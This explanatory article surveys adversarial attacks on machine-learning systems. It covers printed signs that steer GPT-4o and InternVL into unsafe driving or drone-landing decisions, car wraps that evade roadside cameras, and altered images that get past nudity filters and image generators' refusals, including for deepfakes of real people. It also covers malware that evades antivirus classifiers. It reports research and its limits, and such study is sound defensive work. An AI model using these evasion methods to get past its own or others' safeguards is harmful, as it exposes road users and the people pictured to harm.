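The team attacked OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, which anyone can download. For the driving task they used DriveLM, a research system that gives the model six camera views from around a car, asks it a series of questions about the scene, and gets back an action such as braking or turning left. When the team pasted signs into real street photographs, GPT-4o chose the action the attacker wanted 81.8% of the time and InternVL 54.7%. In two other tasks, drones had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing or find a particular police car.

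Those driving results come from photographs the attacker used to design the sign. The table gives results for new pictures and for a physical test on a small robotic car. Each cell shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, first without the sign and then with it.

| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, new street photographs | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone landing, new pictures | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
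| Finding a police car, new pictures | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign at the side | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

The InternVL driving figure overstates the sign's effect. That model already gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new photographs with no sign present, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely gave that answer without the sign, and the sign had a very large effect on it. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates on new pictures to its better text recognition. If they are right, models that recognize text better may be easier to misdirect this way.

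For the physical test, the researchers placed a second robot directly in front of the first, so that the correct command was to stop. They put a printed sign on the second robot or to one side, took pictures with the first robot's camera in varying positions and light, and counted how often the model gave the command to proceed. In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model had therefore detected the obstacle and still gave the wrong command, whereas stickers on a stop sign work by preventing the software from detecting the sign.

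Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car. Even in the robot experiment, they counted a wrong command as a success, rather than a collision. This is a model-level result, and a car on sale might have separate emergency braking that overrides such a command. Their closest test to a system-level one was a simulation in which a drone chose a roof and landed on it. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the hazardous one in 92% of runs with the sign.

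Filtering all text from the image would stop the attack, but the car would then also ignore the road worker's board. Accepting instructions only from known people could work in a household, but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle itself has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task. They leave building such a defence to future work.

### What people have done to driverless cars

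People have stopped driverless cars on real streets by much simpler means. In 2023, as the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo expanded in San Francisco, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. A car with a cone on it flashed its lights and did not move until someone removed the cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports dozens of these incidents over a few months. One Saturday in July, four members met in a park at around 9:30 p.m. and had reached their third and last car by 10:40, according to Mission Local (2023).

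The cones take advantage of the cars' caution. Ziwen Wan, who studied driverless cars at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR, the US public radio network that produced the report, that developers make the software very conservative because a safety violation would be so serious. A car may then stop when it could safely drive on. (Wan worked with open-source data, not with Cruise's or Waymo's software.)

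A Waymo also won't move if a person is too close, as SFist (2026) explains, so a passenger can end up trapped. In one case KQED covered, two men blocked a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while she told them to move. In The New York Times' *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a rider who had been through such an attack in January objected to Waymo's policy of not intervening when a hostile person threatens passengers.

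Others damage the cars. Police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded more than 20 incidents in two years, including slashed tyres, thrown rocks and attempts to force Waymo cars off the road, according to Digital Trends. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco attacked an empty Waymo, which caught fire (Fortune, 2024). More Waymos burned during the Los Angeles protests of June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man after video showed someone standing on a Waymo and pulling pieces off its roof sensor (Los Angeles Times, *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo*, 2026).

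None of these reports mentions an altered sign, and general searches for vandalism, blocking and attacks against robotaxis find no crash or attack that involved one. This is fairly weak evidence that none has happened, because such searches don't cover crash databases or police records of sign tampering. An investigator might also mistake an adversarial sticker for graffiti.

### Who would gain from an altered sign

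Anyone who alters a sign has to go to it in person, and the altered sign affects only the vehicles that pass it. Even those may be unaffected, since most published attacks failed on the commercial cars that researchers tested. There is also no obvious way to make money from causing a car to miss a stop sign.

An attacker who uses a printed sign can leave before any car arrives, whereas someone with a cone or a knife has to act in front of the car's cameras. In San Francisco, prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism over slashed Waymo tyres after onboard cameras captured the incidents, according to the OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024). A vandalism conviction in California can bring a fine, an order to pay for repairs and jail time, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo, Halting Traffic*.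 A sign that caused an injury would presumably lead to much more serious charges.

Protesters want people to notice what they do. A Safe Street Rebel organiser called the cone "a funny image that could captivate people". A sticker that affects only a camera provides no such image. Making a car run a stop sign would also endanger pedestrians and cyclists, the people the group campaigns for.

Pranksters want a quick and visible result too, and they have easier options. Fortune (2026) reported on one who got 50 Waymos ordered to the same San Francisco street. Printed commands could become another easy option, because writing on a board takes no technical skill. If cars came to rely on vision-language models, some people would probably try printed commands for fun, and a sign that worked one time in ten would be enough for a video. Their success rates would probably be lower than those in the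 CHAI experiments, which came from an automated search by an attacker who knew the developer's instructions.

Extorting driverless-car companies by altering road signs looks unpromising. A company that learns of an altered sign can have it cleaned or reroute its cars, and the extortionist would then have to alter another. Collecting the money also increases the chance of getting caught.

Someone who wanted to harm a particular person would have to know the route, the car and how its software responds, and in most cars would also need the driver not to step in. For indiscriminate harm, removing a stop sign is simpler, requires no knowledge of any model, and misleads human drivers as well. An altered sign is less noticeable than a missing one, because people still see a stop sign and don't report it, and only automated cars misread it. That might appeal to someone who wanted driverless cars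 to look dangerous, although none of the reported incidents were of this kind. A car with a stored map of stop signs might still stop whether the sign was altered or removed.

Researchers are the ones who have clearly benefited from altered signs. Universities and companies ran the known tests on commercial cars and got publications and press coverage from them. They could run these tests on a test track or an empty parking roof, without putting anyone on a public road at risk.

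### A car wrap that hides from roadside cameras

Drivers who want to avoid surveillance have a more personal reason to fool a classifier. Flock Safety's roadside cameras capture billions of number plates a month in the United States, along with each car's make, model and colour, so police can see where a driver has been. Police leaders say this helps them find stolen vehicles and missing people, according to OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026).

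At the Def Con hacking conference in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen demonstrated a Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern. The Flock camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026). Swearingen had run about 31 million tests beforehand, using software that repeatedly generated a pattern, checked whether a detection program still recognised the object underneath, and adjusted the pattern. TechSpot reports that, by his account, the software can now beat all 11 open-source detectors he tested. The wrap therefore appears to be a transfer attack, developed on programs that anyone can run and then used against a commercial camera.

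A follow-up by Carscoops (2026) makes the result look less impressive. In tests with Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only if the confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered only the bodywork. It failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

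Even so, the incentives are better than for a road sign. The person who pays for the wrap also benefits from it, potentially at every Flock camera the car passes, and a failed attempt does little more than add one picture to a database. The maker may earn some money too, since Swearingen's project, noRecognition, also produces patterns for clothing.

But a car hidden from the software this way becomes unmistakable to people, including any police officer looking for it. The journalist Benn Jordan has shown a subtler approach, a clear sticker that leaves the plate readable to people but confuses the software. Some opponents of Flock have instead vandalised the cameras, which risks arrest but can stop a camera from recording anyone's car.

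## Nudity filters on uploaded images and image generators

Many social networks and image generators ban or restrict explicit pictures and use image classifiers to enforce these rules. These classifiers are easier to attack than a car's sign reader or a roadside camera because the attacker submits the image file itself, although the site may shrink or compress it.

### From a score to a decision

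Developers train a nudity classifier on explicit and harmless pictures, and the choice of harmless ones greatly affects how well it tells the two apart. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, trained a classifier on 85,000 explicit images. When the harmless examples were 50,000 celebrity photographs, it scored an explicit picture higher than a harmless one only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding 17,000 pictures of women in casual clothes raised this to 72%. Adding another 35,000 pictures of athletes, clothing and single body parts raised it to 94%, because the classifier had to learn that bare skin alone does not make a picture explicit.

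Yahoo's open-source nudity model gives each image a score from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.2 means the image is probably safe and one above 0.8 means it is probably explicit. Google's SafeSearch instead rates how likely an image is to belong to each of five categories, such as "adult" and "medical", on a five-step scale from very unlikely to very likely.

The platform can then automatically remove pictures that score above a high threshold, publish those below a low one, and send the rest to human reviewers. On such a platform, lowering a picture's score from 0.95 to 0.5 achieves little, because a reviewer will then see what it shows. The evader has to get the score below the lower threshold.

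### Facebook's four layers

Large platforms also examine who is posting and how. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of them a Meta employee, describe Facebook's spam defence as a funnel of four layers. Their example is a spammer who posts a pornographic image with text luring people to click a link.

The automation layer detects actions by scripts and bots. It blocks attackers who submit many slightly different images in quick succession, as most query-based attacks require. The access layer checks whether the poster legitimately obtained the right to post, since most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen accounts. The activity layer examines behaviour, such as how fast an account acts, what mix of things it does and how it interacts with other users. Only the application layer examines the content itself, for nudity, hate speech and other banned material. If the other layers work, most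 of the violations that reach it are small in scale and come from real users.

Suppose a script posts an altered image from a stolen account and the post disappears. The content classifier may have recognised the nudity, or Facebook may have detected the script, the stolen account or the unusual pace of posting. The spammer can try to find out which by changing one thing at a time, but the layers of detection also affect one another. For example, if a detector rates the account as possibly fake, Facebook may lower the account's posting limit. The next test may then fail because of that limit, regardless of the image.

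Facebook uses a separate response layer to decide whether to ban the user, remove the content, show a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) or wait, which makes the outcome even harder to interpret. Two identical posts can get different responses, and if Facebook detects a post but leaves it up for a while, the attack appears to have succeeded.

An attacker searching for the content classifier's decision boundary might need correct verdicts on ten versions of an image, five of which the classifier would pass. If the other layers block half of all posts at random, all five get through only 1 time in 32. If any of the five is blocked, the attacker wrongly concludes that the classifier rejected it and continues the search in the wrong direction.

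A small site that uses a public moderation service has less of this protection, because an attacker can open an account with the same service, test images there until one passes, and upload only that one to the site.

### How spammers disguised explicit advertisements

Successful evasion is hard to study because it goes undetected. Yuan and colleagues therefore built their own detector to look for advertisements that use sexual images to promote things like porn sites, gambling and illegal pharmacies. They ran it on 4,042,698 images that they had collected in 2018 from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban explicit pictures.

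Such an advertisement has to show a web address, account name or QR code, and it has to leave some of the nudity recognisable to keep its audience. The detector therefore looked for text and codes, and it located each person in the picture and examined each one separately, so that noise elsewhere in the image mattered less. It then kept only the images that at least one of four well-known nudity detectors had missed.

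It found 4,353 of them, about one in a thousand images. Of these, 35.6% evaded all four detectors, and the best single detector caught only 39.7%. These figures are a poor guide to how the detectors performed on explicit images in general, because the sample leaves out every image that all four caught and any that the platforms had removed before the team could collect them.

The spammers used seven main kinds of alteration. They added visual noise to 48.9% of the images, covered part of the body in 34.8%, showed 24.9% at an angle and used blurring in 19.0%. Colour changes, overlaid textures and semi-transparent layers each appeared in under 4%. Many spammers combined methods, and 816 images had at least three kinds of alteration.

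Noise and blur degrade the edges that a neural network extracts in its first layer. Yuan and colleagues confirmed this by inspecting that layer in Yahoo's model. Changing an image's colours removes the skin tones that many detectors rely on.

People could easily see these alterations. Yuan and colleagues also searched for the nearly invisible changes common in academic research and found none. A spammer has little reason to hide the alteration, because viewers only need to recognise the picture and read the contact details. Phishers who blur or crop a company's logo also rely on viewers recognising it despite the changes.

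The spammers posted their images from 3,552 accounts, of which 1,676 were hijacked legitimate accounts. One image appeared 4,171 times, posted by 251 users under 298 posts, and one campaign used 1,325 images to promote a handful of sex apps. Stolen accounts help spammers get past checks on access, but Facebook's activity layer is designed to catch behaviour like posting one picture thousands of times. Some spammers apparently also reused other advertisers' pictures after erasing the contact details.

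Platforms and detectors have changed since 2018, but illicit advertising continues. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) describes an arms race in which illicit advertisers keep moving between search engines, legitimate websites and social networks.

Disguise also works against newer models that review paid advertisements. In *ARGUS*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a review system at the Chinese technology company Tencent and test it on 2,000 advertisements disguised by tricks such as blurring and replacing words with others that sound the same. The figures below are for recall, the share of rule-breaking advertisements that a model catches.

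| Model | Ordinary advertisements | Disguised advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 71.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 58.2% | 47.3% |
| ARGUS | 83.5% | 78.3% |

ARGUS learns from debates between models about ambiguous advertisements. One model generates arguments that the advertisement breaks a rule, another generates arguments that it doesn't, and a third decides between them using the relevant policy text. The model being trained is rewarded for matching both the decision and the reasoning behind it. Ji and colleagues think this teaches it to look for the advertiser's intent, which changes less than the image's appearance when an advertisement is disguised.

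Recall alone can't confirm this, because a model can also raise its recall by flagging more of everything. A live trial on Tencent's advertising platform gives some reassurance, because the rate of missed violations fell from 1.42% to 0.92% and the false-positive rate also fell slightly, from 0.35% to 0.32%. The new rules in the study covered tutoring, body image, investment tips, high-pressure selling and health claims, so the recall figures show how much a disguise can weaken advertisement review, not how many explicit pictures get through.

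### Simple changes against current moderation services

Some companies now sell moderation services built on large general-purpose models, which ought to understand pictures better than the detectors of 2018. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested whether these services are also harder to fool, submitting about 600,000 queries in total to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google SafeSearch. OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o. Amazon and Google haven't disclosed enough to tell what kind of model they use.

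To compare the three services, the team drew 1,000 pictures at random from a large pornography dataset. OpenAI's service flagged 912 of the unaltered pictures, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985. The team then applied seven changes that anyone can make with ordinary image software: two types of blur, two types of noise, greyscale, inverted colours and swapped colour channels. The attack success rate is the share of originally flagged pictures that a service no longer flagged after a change.

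Strong blur or noise can destroy a picture, which would make a safe verdict meaningless. Alecci and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the picture's structure survived, on a standard scale where 1 means identical. The last row of the table shows speckle noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, with a similarity of at least 0.6.

| Change | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
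| Greyscale | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Inverted colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Speckle noise, limited strength | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

The three services differed most on inverted colours, which suggests that this weakness is specific to Amazon's model or its training data. Speckle noise was a problem for all three, so a platform could not avoid it by switching provider. Noise was also the most common alteration in the 2018 advertisements.

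The team sent the pictures directly to the services, so these results cover the models alone and not the other checks a social network might run. The results also depend on the threshold for calling a picture unsafe, which Amazon and Google leave to the customer. The researchers counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon returned any warning label, or if Google rated at least one relevant category "likely" or higher. A platform that also blocked pictures Google rated "possible" would catch more altered pictures but flag more harmless ones.

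When there was no limit on their strength, random noise got every picture past OpenAI's service and blur got at least 86% past it. The service's verdicts are therefore unstable, but a spammer couldn't use a picture too noisy to recognise. Even colour inversion, which preserves every outline, may make an advertisement much less appealing.

OpenAI's service did worse on more varied material. Inverting the colours got 34.66% of flagged pictures past it in a collection of sexual, violent and self-harm images, and 21.47% in a collection of hateful memes, compared with 8.11% for the pornography. Pictures of self-harm were the easiest to get through and violent ones generally the hardest. The service had flagged 91% of the pornography but only 23% of the mixed collection and 12% of the memes, so part of the difference may be that many of the flagged pictures in those two collections were borderline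 cases, which a small change could push below the threshold. OpenAI's documentation says that the service checks for hate only in text, so it must have flagged the memes for some other reason.

Alecci and colleagues recommend layered systems that combine several signals and pass uncertain cases to further checks or to people, but they did not test any defence. One option is to check several versions of each upload, such as the original, a colour-inverted copy and a copy with the noise removed. This means more work for every upload, and each check can raise a false alarm. If each check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures, five checks could wrongly flag up to 2.5%.

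### Altered images that pass as something else

Simple changes visibly damage the picture, but a gradient-based attack can leave it almost intact. Recent evidence suggests that such attacks now work on commercial services whose inner workings the attacker does not know. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates them on two nudity classifiers and three image generators.

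The researchers used a transfer attack. An image model converts a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers changed explicit pictures slightly until publicly available models produced similar numbers for them and for pictures of toys, then submitted the altered pictures to the commercial services. They deliberately used a basic technique, about ten years old, to show the least that an attacker could achieve.

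The researchers started with ten explicit images. Two commercial detectors, NSFW Check and Nyckel, identified all ten as pornographic, with average confidence above 98%. Three image generators refused every request to turn them into cartoons. The researchers then made ten altered versions of each image, 100 in total. Neither detector flagged any of them, and both rated them neutral with average confidence above 90%. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Image 2 accepted 94 of the 100 requests, xAI's Grok-Imagine-Image-Pro 92 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview 82. Acceptance ranged from 70% to 100% depending on the kind of toy the alteration imitated.

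The 100 pictures came from only ten originals, so they are less varied than 100 unrelated pictures would be. Even so, the attack did much better than most transfer attacks against cars. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that this kind of attack transfers well because different models have similar low-level representations of images. The digital setting probably helps too.

The resulting cartoons still showed the nudity in the original, which is odd if the model took the picture for a toy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two parts of the system process the picture differently. One probably uses the list of numbers, which the attack has changed, to decide whether to accept the request. The other draws the new picture from the visible content, which is nearly unchanged.

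This is especially dangerous when the picture shows a real person. In late 2025, people used Grok to generate millions of sexual deepfakes, mostly of women, and the social network X responded with stricter checks on edits of women's pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested these checks with pictures of AI-generated people. The model refused every request to remove clothing from the unaltered pictures of women but accepted 81% of the requests after the pictures were altered. It accepted the same requests for men, so an attacker only had to make the model misidentify the person in the picture. Refusing these requests for everyone would prevent this attack.

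The researchers also tested Google's protection for public figures by submitting photographs of them with a harmless request to show the person smoking a cigar by a pool. The model refused every request with an original photograph and accepted 86% of those with an altered one. In a sample the team checked by hand, most of the generated pictures matched the person exactly, and the rest showed only a resemblance.

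The attack's changes can be noticeable in high-resolution pictures. The attack is also less effective on pictures with prominent text, because the models recognize text well. This could hinder spammers, whose pictures have to include contact details, more than people who start with an ordinary photograph.

Zhang and colleagues tested no defence either, and are pessimistic about making the models themselves robust. They argue that even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker could make several versions and test them privately before using one. They disclosed the findings to xAI in February 2026 and report no response.

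### Three places for a filter in an image generator

A user who types a request into an image generator has less control over the image than one who uploads a picture, because the system creates the pixels. The operator can check the prompt before generation, the partial image during it, or the finished image afterward. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided at each step by a numerical representation of the prompt.

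A prompt filter saves computation because it can stop a request before image generation begins. It is also the easiest of the three to attack, since an attacker can reword a prompt and still get the same kind of image. Researchers have got past prompt filters with misspellings, substitute words and strings that look meaningless to people but still lead the generator to produce an explicit image.

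*Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial text filters from OpenAI, Microsoft and Alibaba's Aliyun on equal numbers of harmless and sexual prompts. Most of the sexual prompts were disguised using published attack methods. The filters classified between 57% and 73% of the prompts correctly, where guessing would get 50%. OpenAI's filter got 66%, about the same as a filter that passed every harmless prompt but caught only a third of the sexual ones.

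But OpenAI's filter gave an unsafe prompt a higher score than a harmless one 93% of the time. It could largely tell them apart, and many of the unsafe prompts must have scored below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts would also have blocked 35% of the harmless ones.

Yang and colleagues propose a detector that works during generation. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the noise it should remove, and this prediction already contains information about the final picture. A disguised prompt may be worded nothing like a plain one, but it has to produce a similar picture, so the noise predictions are similar too. Using the predictions from an early step in a 50-step process, the detector classified 94% of the same prompts correctly. When tuned to catch 95% of the unsafe prompts, it blocked only 7% of the harmless ones.

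Those harmless prompts were captions of everyday photographs, which are fairly easy to tell from sexual requests. Prompts for figure drawings or medical illustrations would be a harder test. The attacks were designed to beat other defences, and an attacker who knew about this detector could search for prompts that fool it. The tests covered only older versions of the open model Stable Diffusion.

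Another approach changes the generation process so that the model avoids producing nudity. Yang and colleagues tested three versions, and attack prompts still succeeded between 53% and 77% of the time on average.

A filter on the finished image doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. The user also can't blur or invert the picture before the check, as an uploader can. The main drawback is wasted computation, because the system must generate a picture before it can reject it. Such a filter can still miss explicit images. The three generators that Zhang and colleagues attacked delivered explicit cartoons, so if they checked their finished images, those checks failed as well.

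*InGuard* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba, combines checks at several points. It sorts prompts into unsafe, risky and harmless ones, and blocks only the unsafe ones outright. For a risky prompt, it adjusts the numerical representation so that the user may get a safe picture instead of a refusal. Partway through generation, another detector estimates the finished image and can stop the process, which saves at least half of the steps when it does. On five recent open models, the system achieved a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, at least as high as that of separate filters before and after generation, and it interfered with harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less often. The team built both the defence and the test prompts, so attackers with other methods might do better.

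The same study shows that attack prompts can quickly become less effective on newer models. On the five newer models without these filters, prompts from one attack on older Stable Diffusion models produced pornographic images 45% to 60% of the time, while prompts from another did so only 1% to 26% of the time. Ordinary descriptions of real explicit pictures worked 31% to 77% of the time, and worked better than both sets of attack prompts on four of the five models, so a user of an unfiltered model hardly needs an attack. Filters of this kind mainly protect services that the operator controls, because anyone who downloads an open model and runs it privately can leave them out.

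### One success or thousands

Commercial spammers need many visible posts because only a small share of viewers will click on a link or contact the advertiser, and they have to replace accounts that get banned. The harm grows with the number of posts, so a platform that blocks 90% of them prevents roughly 90% of the harm and may make the business unprofitable. Facebook's checks on automation, accounts and behaviour suit this problem well because it is hard to post thousands of advertisements while behaving like an ordinary user.

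Someone who wants to post one banned picture, or get one explicit image from a generator, can stop after the first success. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Such a person also looks like a normal user to the first three layers, so detection depends mostly on the content classifier. Limits on repeated attempts help, and so does the risk of losing an account with years of contacts and photographs. But in many cases the user can go to a site that permits explicit material, which makes an elaborate attack hardly worth the trouble.

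Someone making sexual images of a real person needs to get past the filter only once, and the person pictured bears the harm. A filter that stops nine attempts out of ten may prevent very little if the abuser keeps trying, because a single image can be copied without limit. An evasion rate that would be a nuisance in a spam filter is therefore a serious failure in a nudity filter.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines this practice, often called AI nudification, on the message board 4chan. Over 41 days, the researchers collected 3,661 threads with 80,366 posts containing images and videos. Some users post requests and others fulfil them, so requesters need no technical skill. One capable provider can serve many requesters, which gives providers more reason to learn how to get past a filter. The study also points to evidence that the targets are increasingly private people from the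 users' own social circles. It cites an estimate that people have used Grok to generate 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

A spammer can tolerate visible noise on an advertisement, and the images from 2018 suggest that simple changes are enough. Someone who wants to edit a photograph of a real person needs a clean original to give the generator, so the nearly invisible alterations that Zhang and colleagues tested are more useful to them. These alterations take more skill than adding noise, but once someone has written a program for the method, others can use it without understanding it.

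### What strict filters cost

Lowering the threshold to catch more altered pictures also adds false positives, which can outnumber the correct flags. Suppose a site receives a million pictures, of which 1,000 are explicit. If its classifier catches 90% of the explicit ones and wrongly flags 0.32% of the rest, the rate in Tencent's live trial, it flags 900 explicit pictures and about 3,200 harmless ones, so nearly four out of five flagged pictures are harmless.

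Human reviewers can correct many of these errors, but they are slow and expensive, and the work exposes them to disturbing material. In the Tencent trial, the new system raised the share of advertisements that needed no human review from 68.5% to 76.2%, which left about a quarter fewer for people to check.

Filters can wrongly block paintings of nudes, guides to breast examination and news photographs of war victims, because these images look like banned material and differ from it mainly in purpose. A separate "medical" category like Google's can help a platform treat health images differently, but it doesn't determine whether a picture of a wounded body is news or is there only to shock.

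Research on evasion gives little idea of how often platforms wrongly remove harmless pictures, because it mostly measures the opposite error. Alecci and colleagues, for instance, counted the unsafe pictures that passed but not the safe ones that the services blocked. Yuan and colleagues provide a little direct evidence. In a trial, their detector wrongly flagged 21 of 250 harmless pictures: eight of women, six from comic books, four of athletes and three of hands or feet. The rate of false alarms must have been much lower when they ran the detector on the two platforms, where it flagged only about one image in a thousand. Still, any classifier that relies on skin and body shape could plausibly make the same kinds of mistake, and the comic-book errors suggest that drawn or painted art is especially difficult.

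Much of the harm from a wrongly blocked picture falls on the person who posted it. An artist may lose sales, and a health charity may fail to reach the people it wants to inform. They can appeal if the platform allows it, but a news picture may no longer be timely when a reviewer restores it. A spammer can alter a blocked picture and try again within minutes, but a museum or clinic is unlikely to disguise its pictures to get them past a filter.

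## Malware classifiers, from the Cylance bypass to tests on commercial antivirus

A spammer can blur a picture heavily and still get the message across, but one wrong byte can stop a program from starting. This limits the changes malware authors can make. It also makes experiments harder to interpret, because an altered file that passes a scanner may be broken and therefore harmless.

### Judging a file before and while it runs

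Static detection examines a file without running it. Its oldest form looks for signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware. A machine-learning classifier can also flag files that match no signature. It may use features such as the file's size, the text inside it and the Windows functions it uses. Behavioural detection runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what it does, such as which files it changes and which servers it contacts.

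Antivirus companies keep most of their designs secret. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) infer from what the companies do publish that Windows products usually run the fastest check first. Matching signatures takes hundredths of a second, a static classifier takes a fraction of a second, and behavioural analysis often takes several seconds. Products also keep an allowlist of programs known to be harmless, because a false alarm about part of Windows or a popular application can cost customers money and damage the vendor's reputation.

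Both kinds of detection can miss malware. A static scan can't examine code that a program downloads later or unpacks only in memory. A sandbox runs each program for a limited time, and some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and delays its harmful actions.

Attackers can also evade behavioural classifiers by adding activity. In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) made malware issue extra requests to the operating system, which fooled two research models up to 99% of the time. About 89% of the altered programs kept their original behaviour. The main difficulty was that the same malware can act differently each time it runs, so additions planned around one recording may fail on the next run. The team therefore recorded several runs before choosing the additions.

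### What an altered program has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues, who drew the distinction between problem space and feature space, stated the attacker's task in terms of working programs. In simplified form, the attacker looks for a series of changes T to a malicious program z such that

f(φ(T(z))) < τ

Here φ turns a program into features, f turns the features into a score, and τ is the threshold. T must also meet the four parts of the problem-space constraint: the attacker can make the changes, and the altered program still works, looks plausible and survives any clean-up, such as removing unreachable code.

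The features of the altered program are then

φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects that came with it. Suppose a piece of borrowed code contains a feature that lowers the score by 0.4, along with a web address that raises it by 0.1. The attacker gains only 0.3, and has to choose between pieces of code by their total effect.

Many Android detectors record only whether each feature is present or absent. Adding a feature usually doesn't break the app, but removing one may take out something the malware needs, so most attacks on these detectors only add content. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, and found an evasive version of every malicious app they tested.

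### The video game that lowered Cylance's scores

In July 2019, researchers at the Australian security company Skylight Cyber showed that added content could also defeat a commercial antivirus product. The product was made by Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought earlier that year, and was built around a machine-learning model. The researchers studied the copy that runs on customers' computers and found that its model was strongly biased towards one video game. When they added text from the game's program file to unrelated malware, the malware's score improved so much that the product usually let it through.

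Skylight reported that its bypass worked on close to 90% of 384 malicious files. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, put the success rate at about 85%. Ponte and colleagues cite the CERT warning as evidence that attackers with partial knowledge can beat commercial systems.

BlackBerry Cylance replied that the bypass was not universal, because it affected one component of the product and only in certain circumstances. The company began updating its cloud-based scoring within days. It said it had removed the features that were easiest to tamper with, added checks for manipulated features, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence.

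A classifier may have good reason to count some features in a file's favour. If a game uses unusual graphics and networking code, recognising the game can prevent a false alarm. But anyone can copy such features into another file. An allowlist doesn't have this weakness if it identifies each program by a hash, a short code calculated from the entire file, because adding anything to a file changes its hash. However, such a list also fails to recognise new versions of a program, which software makers release often.

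### A contest with working malware

Microsoft and several security companies tested this kind of evasion in a public contest in 2020. Contestants received working malware and had to get it past machine-learning detectors without changing what it did in a sandbox. Fabrício Ceschin and colleagues won an evasion challenge by encoding the malware and hiding it inside another program, so that the static classifiers mostly analyzed the outer program. Their method didn't need gradients. Malware authors pay for similar ways of hiding their code.

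The contest also had a defenders' side, which Erwin Quiring and colleagues won with a system that combined several models and defences, so an attack that exploited a weakness in one could still fail against another.

### Seven Android detectors and twenty tries

A malware author may learn nothing from a detector except whether it flagged the file. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, designed an attack for this situation that makes at most 20 queries per app. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a program on a substitute detector before attacking the real one. At each step, the program either adds a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the current version to the detector. It receives a large reward when the app passes and a small penalty for each addition and each failed submission. Over many attempts, it learns which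 additions tend to work and when to submit.

The team tested this on seven research detectors with three sets of features, using malware from a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps. Across 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average and used 7.4 queries per app. When the substitute differed from the target only in the apps used for training, the success rate was 96.6%. It was still 73.0% when the design, the features and the training year all differed.

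Learning a strategy worked much better than reusing apps that had already fooled the substitute. Those apps fooled the target only 43.3% of the time, probably because each one suited the substitute's decision boundary. With the learned strategy, the attacker could keep adding code until the target's classification changed.

But the learning explains only part of the attack's success, since a version that chose its additions and query timing at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time. Much of the weakness therefore lies in the detectors, because adding almost any harmless code tends to lower their scores.

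The researchers calculated each addition's effect on the features and did not run all the altered apps, so the success rates depend on those calculations being right. They attacked only malware that every detector had originally caught, which is the correct way to measure an attack but leaves out how much malware the detectors were already missing. The detectors misclassified 63.8% of the malware from 2022, although they had trained on apps from the year before. That figure fell to 46.9% under a stricter definition of malware, which required four antivirus engines to flag an app instead of two. Even so, a malware author with a new app would have had a good chance of getting past these detectors without any attack.

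### Altered files on commercial antivirus

*PhantomCall* (2026) covers both research classifiers and commercial antivirus engines. The attack gives a Windows program extra functions that run but have no effect. Some classifiers examine the graph of which functions call which others, and the added functions change that graph. Because they run, a tool that removes unreachable code would leave them in place.

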